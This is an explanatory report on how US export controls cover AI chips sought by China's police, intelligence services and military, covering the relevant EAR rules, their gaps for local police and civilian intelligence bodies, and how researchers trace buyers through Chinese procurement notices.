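# How US Export Controls Track AI Chips Bought by China's Security Services

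## The chips, the security services and the US licensing system

The United States restricts exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it separately restricts what many Chinese police, intelligence and military organizations may buy from American suppliers. Both restrictions are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Enforcement often depends on who the end-user is, meaning the person or organization that finally receives and uses the hardware. The end-user may well differ from the buyer on the invoice, because a security service can obtain computers through a university, a reseller, a shell company or a rented data center. Officials, chip sellers' compliance staff and outside researchers try to trace such purchases, mostly from scattered and incomplete records.

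### What the chips do

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen. Drawing requires the same simple arithmetic on millions of pixels, so a GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units that work at the same time. An ordinary processor has at most a few dozen cores, which are suited to more varied instructions. The neural networks behind current AI mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and that work can be divided up in the same way. A chip also has to move numbers in and out of its memory, which is usually what limits its speed when a trained language model answers a question.

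Data centers rarely buy these chips individually. They buy AI servers, which typically contain eight GPUs, ordinary processors that supply them with data, and fast links that let the GPUs work together on one problem. The EAR cover both advanced chips and computers that contain them. Either counts as a controlled chip when its performance exceeds the thresholds at which the EAR require a license for China.

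The main measure is "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Since late 2023 the main threshold has been 4,800, with lower thresholds for chips that have high performance relative to their area. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its score of a little under 2,400 was below every threshold then in force.

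Security services want this hardware for recognising faces, searching recordings and documents, and cracking passwords. Face recognition software turns each face in a video frame into a list of numbers and compares that list with a database, and a GPU can do this for many camera feeds at once. Intelligence services hold far more recordings, messages and documents, in many languages, than their staff could hear or read, and speech recognition and translation models turn these into searchable text. Computers usually store a password as a hash, the output of a function that is hard to reverse, so an attacker guesses a password, hashes the guess and looks for a match. GPUs suit this work because each guess is independent, so one card can test many at once, reaching billions a second against older hash functions.

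Language models are the newest and best-documented use. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe an August 2025 request from a unit of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for a system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The unit wanted it for translation, extracting key information, analyzing flight paths and comparing images. Another request concerned command and control of a group of unmanned vehicles, and a third concerned a DeepSeek model for propaganda and "psychological attack".

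These tasks need very different amounts of hardware. Training a leading language model takes thousands of controlled chips, but running one takes only a few. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, occupies 140 gigabytes, which is less than the combined memory of two Nvidia H100s. McFaul and Bresnick found that a PLA laboratory requested sixteen H100s in May 2025 for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling with models of about that size. Sixteen chips fill two servers, and a purchase that small would not be visible in any statistics on trade between the two countries.

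### The security services

The Ministry of Public Security (MPS) leads China's police. According to Haver's *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, provinces have public security departments under the ministry, cities and counties have public security bureaus, and below those are sub-bureaus and police stations. The local bodies answer to the ministry but have a fair amount of autonomy and make their own purchases, so the Chinese police are a very large number of separate customers. In late 2021, for instance, the police of Kashgar, a city in Xinjiang, issued bidding documents for maintenance work that included a "facial comparison early warning system". The system was part of the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a predictive policing system that collects personal data on Xinjiang's residents and flags people for investigation.

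Public security bodies also do intelligence work, so the line between police and intelligence service is much less sharp than the ministries' names suggest. The MPS has a political security bureau that collects information on dissidents, religious groups and ethnic minorities, in China and abroad. Haver found that the Guangxi regional police sought in 2018 to renew leases on servers in Hong Kong and the United States for a system for this kind of work.

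The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence and counterintelligence service, and it has absorbed much of the foreign intelligence work the MPS once did. It too has provincial departments and local bureaus that run their own operations. In 2021 the US Justice Department charged officers of the Hainan provincial department over a hacking campaign, alleging that they had worked through a front company posing as an ordinary technology business. The MSS would also have good reason to hide its purchases of servers.

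Two other bodies are easy to misclassify. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force for internal security and, despite its name, is no longer part of the police system. The MPS shared authority over it until reforms in the late 2010s placed it solely under the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps is a state organization, part company and part militia, that runs farms, businesses and cities in Xinjiang. It has its own police bureau and prisons, and Haver found some of those prisons buying American hard drives for surveillance.

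In the PLA, an intelligence bureau under the Joint Staff Department serves the high command, and the services and regional commands have their own reconnaissance units. Most of the military's cyber units belonged to the Strategic Support Force until April 2024, when China dissolved it and made them a separate Cyberspace Force. The military also has many universities and laboratories, which buy computing equipment for research and can look much like civilian institutions from the outside.

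Public evidence is richest for the PLA, thinner for the police and thinnest for the MSS. McFaul and Bresnick, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, drew on thousands of the PLA's AI-related procurement documents from three years. Hundreds of requests published between 2023 and 2026 sought American-designed AI hardware. But a request does not prove a delivery, many of the documents require domestic technology, and the researchers say they cannot judge how extensively the PLA uses American chips. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. The requests count against a strong reading of that claim, because they show that some units wanted the chips in 2025, but they do not show how many units obtained any.

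Haver used the same kind of record for the police, but her material ends in 2022 and best documents other kinds of hardware. For example, Xinjiang police bodies appear to have bought at least 481 hard drives that year. GPUs appear only indirectly, through the surveillance companies that supply the police and that depended on chips from Nvidia and Intel. There is no comparable collection of tenders for the MSS. Public knowledge of it comes largely from indictments, leaks and studies of hacking groups, and little of that concerns computer purchases. This ranking reflects how much each body lets the public see, not how much each one buys.

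### Licenses, destinations and end-users

BIS draws its main powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act covers dual-use items, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes as having both civilian applications and applications related to the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. The law-enforcement category brings police equipment within the act's scope. BIS lists the items it controls on the Commerce Control List, and the EAR set out which of them need a license, for which places and for what reason.

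A license is the government's permission for a particular exporter to send particular items to particular recipients. The requirement covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. It also covers many foreign-made goods that contain American content or derive from American technology. If a licensed buyer in Shenzhen hands a server to a police bureau across the street, the EAR govern that transfer.

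The rules that determine whether a transaction needs a license are separate from the policy BIS uses to review the application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse the application. According to the Congressional Research Service, some lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export, although BIS has said that it can still approve individual applications. Under case-by-case review, BIS and other agencies decide based on the facts of the application, with no presumed outcome.

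US export controls can require a license because of where a chip is going or who will use it. A destination-based control applies to everyone in a country. If a chip needs a license for China, a sale to a games studio in Shanghai requires one just as a sale to a missile institute does, and the exporter has to know only the destination. An end-user-based control applies to particular organizations, which are identified by name or by description. The main list of named organizations is the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025) states that an organization can be added where there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. Controls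 by description use categories such as "military end-user", which can cover an organization that is not on any list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) shows that a listing applies only to the organizations it names. From 9 October 2019, a supplier needed a license to send the Urumqi police any item subject to the EAR, but the listing had no effect on a police bureau in the next province. A listing also may not carry over when a business is sold. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, a phone business that the listed company Huawei sold to a government-backed consortium in 2020. BIS did not list Honor under its new owner, and Honor resumed dealing with American suppliers.

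The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controls AI chip sales according to where the customer is headquartered. This control applies to any company that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, wherever the company takes delivery. In May 2026 guidance, BIS told exporters to keep seeking licenses for these sales (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). To comply, a seller in Singapore or Frankfurt therefore has to find out who owns the customer.

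### How the controls developed

The first measures applied to named users. In October 2019, citing repression in Xinjiang, BIS put the regional police, 19 subordinate bodies and eight technology companies on the Entity List. The companies included the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition firm SenseTime. By Haver's count, 21 public security bodies were on the list at the end of 2020.

Three years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), dated 7 October, placed controls on advanced chips, and the computers that contain them, for the whole of China. To explain the rule, BIS (2022) cited weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses, so the worry about police use carried over from the listings into the chip rules. Nvidia responded with chips for China that stayed just inside the new limits. Its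 A800, for example, was an A100 with the links between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023 and measured chips by total processing performance and performance density (performance relative to chip area). Nvidia then released the H20, which had limited processing performance but fast memory, making it well suited to running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export license too. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or link speeds, and that officials had justified it by the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The company expected charges of up to about $5.5 billion. By August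 2025 BIS had approved H20 sales on the condition that the US government receive 15 percent of the proceeds.

In December 2025, President Trump announced a larger opening, under which Nvidia could sell the far stronger H200 to China in return for a 25 percent payment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The rule kept the license requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips, provided that the chips go from the United States to end-users in China or Macau and the applicant meets a series of conditions.

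The latest change, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with remote computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a license for chips anywhere in the world if the seller knows they will go into a data center that provides significant computing to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that chips will be diverted to places or users their export authorization does not allow.

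### Why case-by-case review puts weight on identity

If BIS refuses every application to send a certain chip to China, it hardly matters for the licensing decision whether the applicant's customer is a search engine company or a front for the MSS. Enforcement is also simpler, because any chip of that type found in a Chinese data center is evidence that somebody broke the rules, whoever is using it.

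Under case-by-case review, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now has to approve some Chinese customers and refuse others, and a mistake about a customer's identity can put controlled chips in the hands of a security service with the government's permission. The January 2026 rule therefore requires applicants to confirm, among other things, that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end-user, that no party to the transaction is on the Entity List, and that no such body will get remote access to the hardware. Each confirmation is a claim about someone's identity, and much of the information behind it comes from the Chinese customer. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year.

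Licensed sales also mean that an H200 in a Chinese server hall may now be legal, so an investigator has to establish who owns it and who logs in to it. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as H200 buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips.

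Alibaba presents a further difficulty because it is both an approved buyer and one of the developers whose language models PLA units have requested in documents that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed. A unit that runs one of those models on other hardware benefits from the chips used to train it without being their end-user in the ordinary sense. The January rule restricts the transfer of trained models in some circumstances, but enforcing that restriction requires tracking files, which is a different problem from tracking servers.

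Shipments of licensed chips to China have stopped for now. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200-generation products there under license in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. Beijing had been restricting imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

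## Which security-service buyers the rules cover

For the confirmations that an H200 license applicant must make, the January 2026 rule refers back to categories that BIS wrote years earlier. Whether a police bureau or an intelligence institute is an acceptable customer therefore depends on the wording of three older controls in part 744 of the EAR: the Entity List (sections 744.11 and 744.16), the military end-user rule (744.21) and the military-intelligence end-user rule (744.22). None of them has a separate category for the police.

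### The Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997 to name organizations that might divert goods to programs for weapons of mass destruction. The grounds have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, according to BIS's *Entity List* guidance. *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* gives examples, such as supporting terrorism and obstructing an official check on where goods have gone. Policing is not among them, but the examples are illustrative, and the section includes "the protection of human rights throughout the world" among US foreign policy interests. BIS added those words in March 2023. Its listings of the Xinjiang police, more than three years earlier, relied on the general wording about national security and foreign policy.

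Under section 744.16 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules, each entry states which items need a license and how officials will review applications. One entry may cover everything subject to the EAR and another only certain goods. Exporters cannot use license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying, unless the entry allows it.

A listing applies when the listed organization is the purchaser, the end-user, or a consignee that receives the goods in transit or at their destination. A sale to an unlisted reseller therefore needs a license if the servers are going to a listed police bureau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also notify an exporter that sales to a particular customer need a license because the customer may be acting as "an agent, front, or shell company" for a listed body. Without such a notice, an unlisted subsidiary that is a separate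 legal entity is generally not covered by its parent's listing. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend listings to companies at least half owned by listed bodies.

BIS has used the list against police mainly in Xinjiang. In October 2019 it listed the regional public security bureau, 18 municipal and county bureaus under it, and the Xinjiang Police College. BIS said they had played a part in abuses against the region's Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslims, whom the authorities were detaining arbitrarily in large numbers and watching with advanced technology. It gave the same reason for listing the eight technology companies, including Hikvision, SenseTime, the camera maker Dahua, the speech recognition firm iFlytek, and the face recognition firms Megvii and Yitu. These entries require a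 license for every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods. BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial and considers a few kinds of protective and detection equipment case by case.

In May 2020 BIS announced two more groups of listings. The first, of nine organizations, again concerned Xinjiang. BIS accused the MPS's Institute of Forensic Science and a textile company of taking part in abuses there, and seven technology companies, including the face recognition firm CloudWalk, of enabling surveillance. It removed the forensic institute from the list in November 2023. The second group consisted of 24 organizations that BIS considered likely to help procure items for military use in China. They included the Harbin Institute of Technology, a university with close military ties, and the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360.

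By July 2024 BIS had listed 103 entities worldwide on human rights grounds, including companies. China has more than 2,800 county-level divisions, and most have a public security bureau or sub-bureau that can buy computers. To cover all of these by name, BIS would have to identify each one and keep up with reorganizations. Any control on unlisted police bureaus as customers has to come from a rule that defines the kind of buyer it covers.

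### The military end-user rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* covers more than armed forces, despite its title. Its definition of "military end user" includes a country's armed services and its "national guard and national police, government intelligence or reconnaissance organizations". The intelligence category excludes military intelligence, which has its own rule. The definition also includes anyone whose activities are meant to support "military end uses", such as producing, operating or maintaining weapons and other military items.

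This definition has applied to Chinese organizations only since mid-2020. Before then, the rule for China covered military uses of an item, whoever the user was. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) announced the change that April, it wrote that it wanted more visibility into such exports and more ability to deny them or attach conditions.

BIS also publishes a Military End-User List, but the list is not exhaustive for organizations in China. An exporter that knows its customer fits the definition needs a license whether or not the customer is listed. (Legally, "knowledge" covers more than certainty.) Outside China, the rule covers only Chinese military end-users that BIS has named.

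Section 744.21 applies to everything subject to the EAR for Russia and Belarus, but only to a list of items for China. Three entries on that list matter for AI hardware, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, a commercial reprint of the regulations as of August 2026. Category 3A991 covers electronic devices and components outside the stricter controls, and chips below the AI thresholds usually belong there. Category 4A994 covers computers, but section 744.21 applies only to those with an "adjusted peak performance" above 0.5. Category 5A992 covers equipment with encryption functions that falls outside the stricter encryption controls, including many mass-market products.

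The performance test in the computer entry is older than the AI chip rules and uses a different measure, called adjusted peak performance. This counts arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, a type found in some supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. AI software mostly works on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a graphics card made for running trained models can score low. But an ordinary server processor with 32 cores, each doing 32 operations on 64-bit numbers per cycle at 2.5 billion cycles a second, performs 2.56 trillion operations per second and scores 0.77 after weighting. Most new AI servers would exceed the limit because of their ordinary processors, while a desktop computer with one graphics card might not. If sold separately, the card would still come under the entry for electronic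 components.

Controlled chips are not on this list because they already need a license for China. The rule still affects how BIS reviews applications to export them. BIS applies a presumption of denial to any item going to a Chinese military end-user if the item is on the list or already needs a license.

### The military-intelligence end-user rule

On paper, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* is the strictest of the three provisions, and it is also the narrowest. It covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organizations of the armed services and national guard. It requires a license for any item subject to the EAR, including ordinary goods that are not on the Commerce Control List, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial. It names only one Chinese body, the Intelligence Bureau of the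 PLA's Joint Staff Department. For organizations inside China this is an example, so a regional command's reconnaissance unit is also covered if it fits the description. Cyberspace Force units that collect intelligence seem to fit as well, although BIS wrote the definition before that force existed.

The MSS is a civilian service, so the military-intelligence rule in section 744.22 does not cover it. That section refers exporters to the military rule in section 744.21 for "other government intelligence or reconnaissance organizations". A supplier therefore needs a license to sell a box of American-made cables to a PLA intelligence unit but can sell the same cables to the MSS without one. Sales to the MSS require a license only if the item is on the military rule's list or under some other control. The difference comes from the law behind the military-intelligence rule, not from the two services'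 interest in AI hardware. When BIS created the rule in January 2021, that law covered "foreign military intelligence services", and Congress did not extend it to security and civilian intelligence services until December 2022.

### The 2024 proposal for police and intelligence categories

In July 2024 BIS used the wider authority to propose removing the police and the civilian intelligence services from the military definition. It published two draft rules on the same day in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

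The draft rule for the police, in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2024), defined a "foreign-security end user" as a governmental or other entity with the authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force" in its official duties. The definition expressly included police and security services at every level, from the ministry down to municipal bureaus. It also included other entities that perform such functions, possibly such as data centers, forensic laboratories, prisons and labor camps. It excluded fire, ambulance and search-and-rescue services. Police forces organized under the military, probably including the People's Armed Police, would have stayed under the military rule.

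The license requirement would have covered everything on the Commerce Control List, for countries under a US arms embargo (China among them) and state sponsors of terrorism. The list includes chips below the AI thresholds, so a seller would have needed a license to supply them to any Chinese police bureau. BIS would have reviewed applications case by case and presumed denial where it found an unacceptable risk of human rights abuse. The draft covered more police bodies and more items than the current military rule, but it would have been milder for the ministry in Beijing, because under the current rule the presumption of denial applies from the start.

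The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed dropping "military" from the military-intelligence category. An "intelligence end user" would have been any government intelligence or reconnaissance organization, or another entity performing functions on its behalf. BIS meant this to include private companies, and the functions it listed included analysis, surveillance and information processing. The control would have covered all items subject to the Export Administration Regulations in 45 countries, with a presumption of denial for license applications involving China.

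BIS's explanation of the proposed definition refers to "intelligence or reconnaissance" organizations, but the draft regulation printed in the Federal Register uses the phrase "intelligence, surveillance, or reconnaissance". Including "surveillance" could have brought a police unit that runs a city's camera network under the definition and subjected it to a much stricter review policy than the one meant for police.

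BIS drafted the police rule drawing on 22 public comments from a July 2020 inquiry into surveillance technology and human rights. In eleven of them, commenters preferred controls on users and uses to controls on lists of products. Exporters objected that surveillance equipment has many ordinary uses, that broad product controls could hold back American companies, and that technical lists soon go out of date. Some commenters worried about controls on face recognition, since carmakers use it to unlock vehicles and airports use it for safety. Others pointed to governments that use it to track people and link their movements to biometric files.

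These commenters supported the general approach of the 2024 draft but had not seen its definitions. An exporter could reasonably object that the definitions leave it unclear whether customs officers, tax inspectors and environmental agencies are security end-users, since they may also monitor or search in the course of their duties. BIS expected the rule to lead to fewer than 200 license applications, which is low for a definition that included every police body in China.

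BIS has not put either category into force. CustomsMobile's *Part 744*, a table of contents from July 2026, still lists the military and military-intelligence rules and has no section for the proposed ones. The draft had reserved section number 744.24 for intelligence end-users, but in November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) assigned that number to the new control on data centers.

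### A county police bureau

If a county public security bureau outside Xinjiang that BIS has not listed wanted to buy an H200 server, the seller would need a license, as it would for any customer in China. The bureau's identity would therefore affect only the license review. That effect would depend on whether the bureau counts as "national police", a term section 744.21 does not define.

A broad reading of "national police" includes county public security bureaus, because China's public security bodies form one hierarchy under a national ministry and one national statute governs their officers. China has no equivalent of the American sheriff's office, which is independent of any federal police. A narrow reading covers only the ministry and the forces it runs directly. If every police force qualified, the word "national" would add nothing, and BIS has used "police" without it elsewhere. County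 bureaus also depend heavily on county governments for money and staff, which supports the narrow reading.

The history of the rules does not fully settle whether the existing definition covers local police. When BIS proposed in 2024 to cover police "at all levels", it implied that the existing phrase did not clearly do so. Yet it also described the change as moving the "national police" into a new category, which suggests that it may only have been clarifying what it already took the phrase to mean. The Xinjiang listings of October 2019 do not show that BIS regarded county bureaus as outside the definition. The military rule did not yet apply to Chinese end-users, so listing the bureaus was the available way to single them out.

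The broad reading fits the Chinese system better, and a cautious exporter would follow it. A court could still accept the narrow reading, particularly in a criminal case, where American judges resolve real ambiguity in favor of the defendant.

If the purchasing bureau is a military end-user, the seller of the H200 server cannot truthfully make the required confirmation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews the application under a presumption of denial. If it is not, the seller may qualify for case-by-case review, but BIS still has grounds to refuse. CustomsMobile's *§ 742.7 Crime control and detection* reprints the rule under which the government licenses police equipment in order to promote human rights. In October 2020 BIS extended that rule's review policy, which weighs the risk of human rights abuse, to items controlled for other reasons. For chips stronger than the H200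 class, the presumption of denial applies whether or not the bureau is a military end-user. The controls therefore cover this purchase either way, provided the seller applies for a license, and the dispute over the bureau's status affects only how likely BIS is to refuse.

Whether county police count as "national police" matters much more when the bureau wants a chip below the thresholds. A seller normally needs no license to ship such a chip to an ordinary Chinese customer. If county police are "national police", the seller needs a license because the chip is on the military rule's item list, and the application faces a presumption of denial. If they are not, the seller can ship without applying, and BIS may never learn of the sale. These weaker chips can still match faces, transcribe recordings or run a modest language model, which is much of what a county bureau would plausibly want.

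BIS can close the gap for particular products or customers. It can require a license for a single product, as it did for the H20 in April 2025. It can also add a bureau to the Entity List, or notify an exporter under section 744.11 that sales to that bureau need a license because of the risk to human rights. BIS has to know about the bureau before it can take either of these last two steps.

### An unlisted MSS research institute

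The phrase "government intelligence or reconnaissance organizations" does not include the word "national," so it covers provincial state security departments as well as the Ministry of State Security (MSS). It should also cover a research institute that is legally part of the MSS. A seller would then need a license to supply the institute with either controlled chips or chips below the thresholds, and both would face a presumption of denial. The institute could still buy general office goods that are not on the military rule's list.

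The rules are less clear about a legally separate institute that does research for the ministry but collects no intelligence itself. An institute that the MSS founded, funds and directs is arguably an intelligence organization, however it is registered. But the current definition does not mention entities that act on behalf of an intelligence service. It does cover those that support "military end uses", but section 744.21 ties that term to weapons and other military items, so translating intercepted messages for a civilian agency would not obviously count. The phrase "performing functions on behalf of" in the 2024 draft would have removed most of this doubt. Under the current text, a below-threshold chip for such an institute might need no license.

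The rules are harder to apply when a buyer hides its connection to the security services. If an institute presents itself as an ordinary academic body, the seller may have no reason to suspect the connection, and the military rule then does not bind the seller even if the institute plainly meets the definition. A controlled chip still requires a license, but the seller may sincerely confirm that the customer is civilian, and BIS would have to discover the connection on its own.

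### A private company that builds police systems

If a company is already on the Entity List, as Hikvision is, its entry determines which restrictions apply, regardless of the chip's performance. An unlisted competitor may do the same work and face no restriction based on its identity, because it is not itself a police force and supplying cameras and software to the police does not generally support a military end use.

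Whether the seller needs a license can depend on what the company does with the hardware. Section 744.21 applies when an item is "intended, entirely or in part," for a military end-user. If the company buys below-threshold servers to install in the ministry's data center, the ministry is the end-user, and the seller needs a license if it knows of the plan. If the servers are for a county bureau, it is again debatable whether the end-user counts as "national police."

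If the company keeps the servers, uses them to train a face recognition model and sells copies of the model to the police, the better reading is that the company is the end-user and the military rule does not apply. BIS could argue otherwise, based on the words "in part", if the company bought the servers solely to fulfil a police contract. Even the 2024 draft might not have covered this arrangement. Under that draft, a contractor that ran a monitoring center for the police would have been performing a police function, but it is doubtful that a company that only sold them the software would have been.

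The company has less freedom with controlled chips, because the sale needs a license in any case and the conditions for H200-class chips bar the company from giving military end-users remote access. If a police bureau logs in to the company's servers, the company might therefore be in breach, again depending on whether that bureau belongs to the "national police".

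## Finding buyers in Chinese procurement records

Much of the public evidence about which Chinese bodies buy AI hardware comes from the buyers' own procurement notices. Chinese public bodies, including the PLA, advertise many of their purchases online, and researchers outside China have found hundreds of notices for controlled chips. Most of the buyers they have identified are military units, universities and research institutes.

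### Where the notices appear

China's Government Procurement Law requires government departments and public institutions, including police bureaus and state universities, to publish most purchases above set values. The notices appear on a national website under the Ministry of Finance and on its provincial counterparts, and many universities post smaller purchases on their own sites. Military procurement follows separate rules, and the PLA runs its own procurement websites. The law does not cover purchases that involve state secrets.

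One purchase can leave several records. The buyer may first announce a planned purchase. A tender, or request for proposals, then gives the specification and invites bids. An award notice names the winner and often the price. If too few suppliers bid, the buyer may declare the tender failed and reissue it. A single-source notice explains why the buyer wants to buy from one supplier without competition. None of these notices shows that the goods arrived.

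Single-source notices can be the most informative, because the buyer has to justify its choice. Haver, who studied police purchases for the security company Recorded Future in 2022, found several that explained why only a foreign product would meet the buyer's needs. In December 2016, the Qinghai provincial police wanted imported cooling and backup power equipment for a data center, and six experts attested that Chinese products could not meet the project's requirements. The Guangdong police bought an American laboratory instrument so that their data would be compatible with the ministry's forensic center's data.

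The PLA can advertise openly for chips that the United States forbids it to have because buying and selling them is legal in mainland China, as the South China Morning Post noted in *Tech war*, an account of tenders that Reuters reviewed in 2024. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related PLA requests from 2023 and 2024. They think the requests are so specific because the PLA hopes to attract commercial suppliers from outside the traditional defense industry. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months.

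### How analysts search them

Analysts start by copying procurement notices in bulk or paying a company that has already done so. C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents for a *New York Times* investigation published in August 2024.

The simplest search is for a chip's name, such as "A100" or "H100". Some notices name only a server, so the analyst has to check which chips the manufacturer puts in that model. Others give only performance figures, partly because Chinese procurement rules discourage buyers from demanding a particular brand. For these, the analyst looks for a combination of figures that few chips meet. The A100 and the A800, for example, both perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and come with 80 gigabytes of memory, so a notice with only those figures fits either. If the notice also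 requires links of 600 gigabytes per second, the A800 doesn't qualify because its links are slower.

Such figures are usually minimums, though, so a newer chip or one from a rival company may also meet them. The Wire China, a business magazine, found that Nanjing University of Science and Technology had awarded a contract worth 3.25 million yuan (about $480,000) for servers containing chips that match Nvidia specifications. This shows what performance the university wanted, but not which company made the chips it received.

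Nobody can read every notice in a large collection, so researchers filter them first. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) gives the fullest published account of this filtering, although it covers military AI purchases of every kind, not only chips. The team picked out candidate award notices using a list of Chinese terms, including those for "graphics processor" and "face recognition". They then sorted the candidates by title, treating words such as "server" and "GPU" as signs that a notice was related to AI, and "hospital", "classroom" and "construction" as signs that it was not. Separately, they used an OpenAI language model to classify each notice against a written definition. They accepted the results on which the two methods agreed, and a person decided the rest. This left 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024.

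Filtering by title can miss chips that are a small part of a larger contract. In late 2022 a PLA signals intelligence unit in Nanjing awarded a 2.56 million yuan contract for building work, and The Wire China reports that the contractor also had to supply four Nvidia workstations. The word "construction" in the title would have counted against such a notice, and an analyst would have to search the full text to find the workstations.

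The next step is to match the names in a notice to real organizations. Chinese companies can change their names or have similar ones, but each registered organization has an 18-character "unified social credit code" that normally stays the same. WireScreen, an American company that sells information about Chinese businesses, based its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) on data that trace company ownership through these codes. A supplier's registry entry can also show when it was founded, how much capital it has and who runs it.

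If a notice gives only a name, the match is less certain. McFaul and colleagues used companies' websites and registration data to credit subsidiaries' contracts to their parents, which reduced 439 repeat winners to 338. To find more subsidiaries, they looked for single-contract winners whose names began with the same four characters as a repeat winner's. This method is sensible, but its matches need checking because Chinese company names usually begin with a place, so the names of unrelated companies can start similarly. Buyers can be harder to look up than suppliers because military units are not in the company registry.

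### One record, from notice to conclusion

*China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* (Burgiss, 2025) describes a purchase that Tsinghua University in Beijing announced on 17 July 2024. The university had chosen Nanjing Gezhiwu Technology to supply "H800 NVL" computing cards with 94 gigabytes of memory and a memory speed of 3.9 terabytes per second. The supplier was to deliver within ten working days of signing and provide service for 36 months.

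The notice names the chip, and the memory figures support the name, because the standard H800 has 80 gigabytes. The figures alone would not have identified the chip, since Nvidia's H100 NVL has the same memory. Both chips are far above the control thresholds. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. Exporters had needed a license to send it there since late 2023, so anyone who shipped these cards to Tsinghua in the summer of 2024 without one would have broken US rules.

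But the notice does not show that anyone did. Ten working days is a short time to bring controlled hardware into China through a third country, so the supplier probably already had the cards in China or knew somebody who did. Those cards could have entered the country lawfully in 2023, or smugglers could have brought them in later. The notice does not show which happened, but the supplier's ownership and trading history might help to settle it.

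The buyer, Tsinghua, is also a civilian university, and nothing in the notice connects the cards to a security service. An analyst can be very confident that Tsinghua selected this company to supply chips that were by then under US export controls. Any claim about delivery, the route into China or military use would need other evidence.

Eight days later, on 25 July 2024, the Logistics Support Department of the Central Military Commission announced that it planned to buy AI servers with H100s to run AI algorithms and train large models. In January 2025 it announced another planned purchase, of a server with eight H100s. The department is plainly military, but the two notices show only that it wanted to buy the chips. They don't establish that it is among the Chinese bodies, including military ones, that Burgiss says "have procured NVIDIA chips as if no rules existed".

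### Military buyers

The largest published study of the PLA's demand for these chips is *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026), a WireScreen report based on more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of them name a particular AI chip. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

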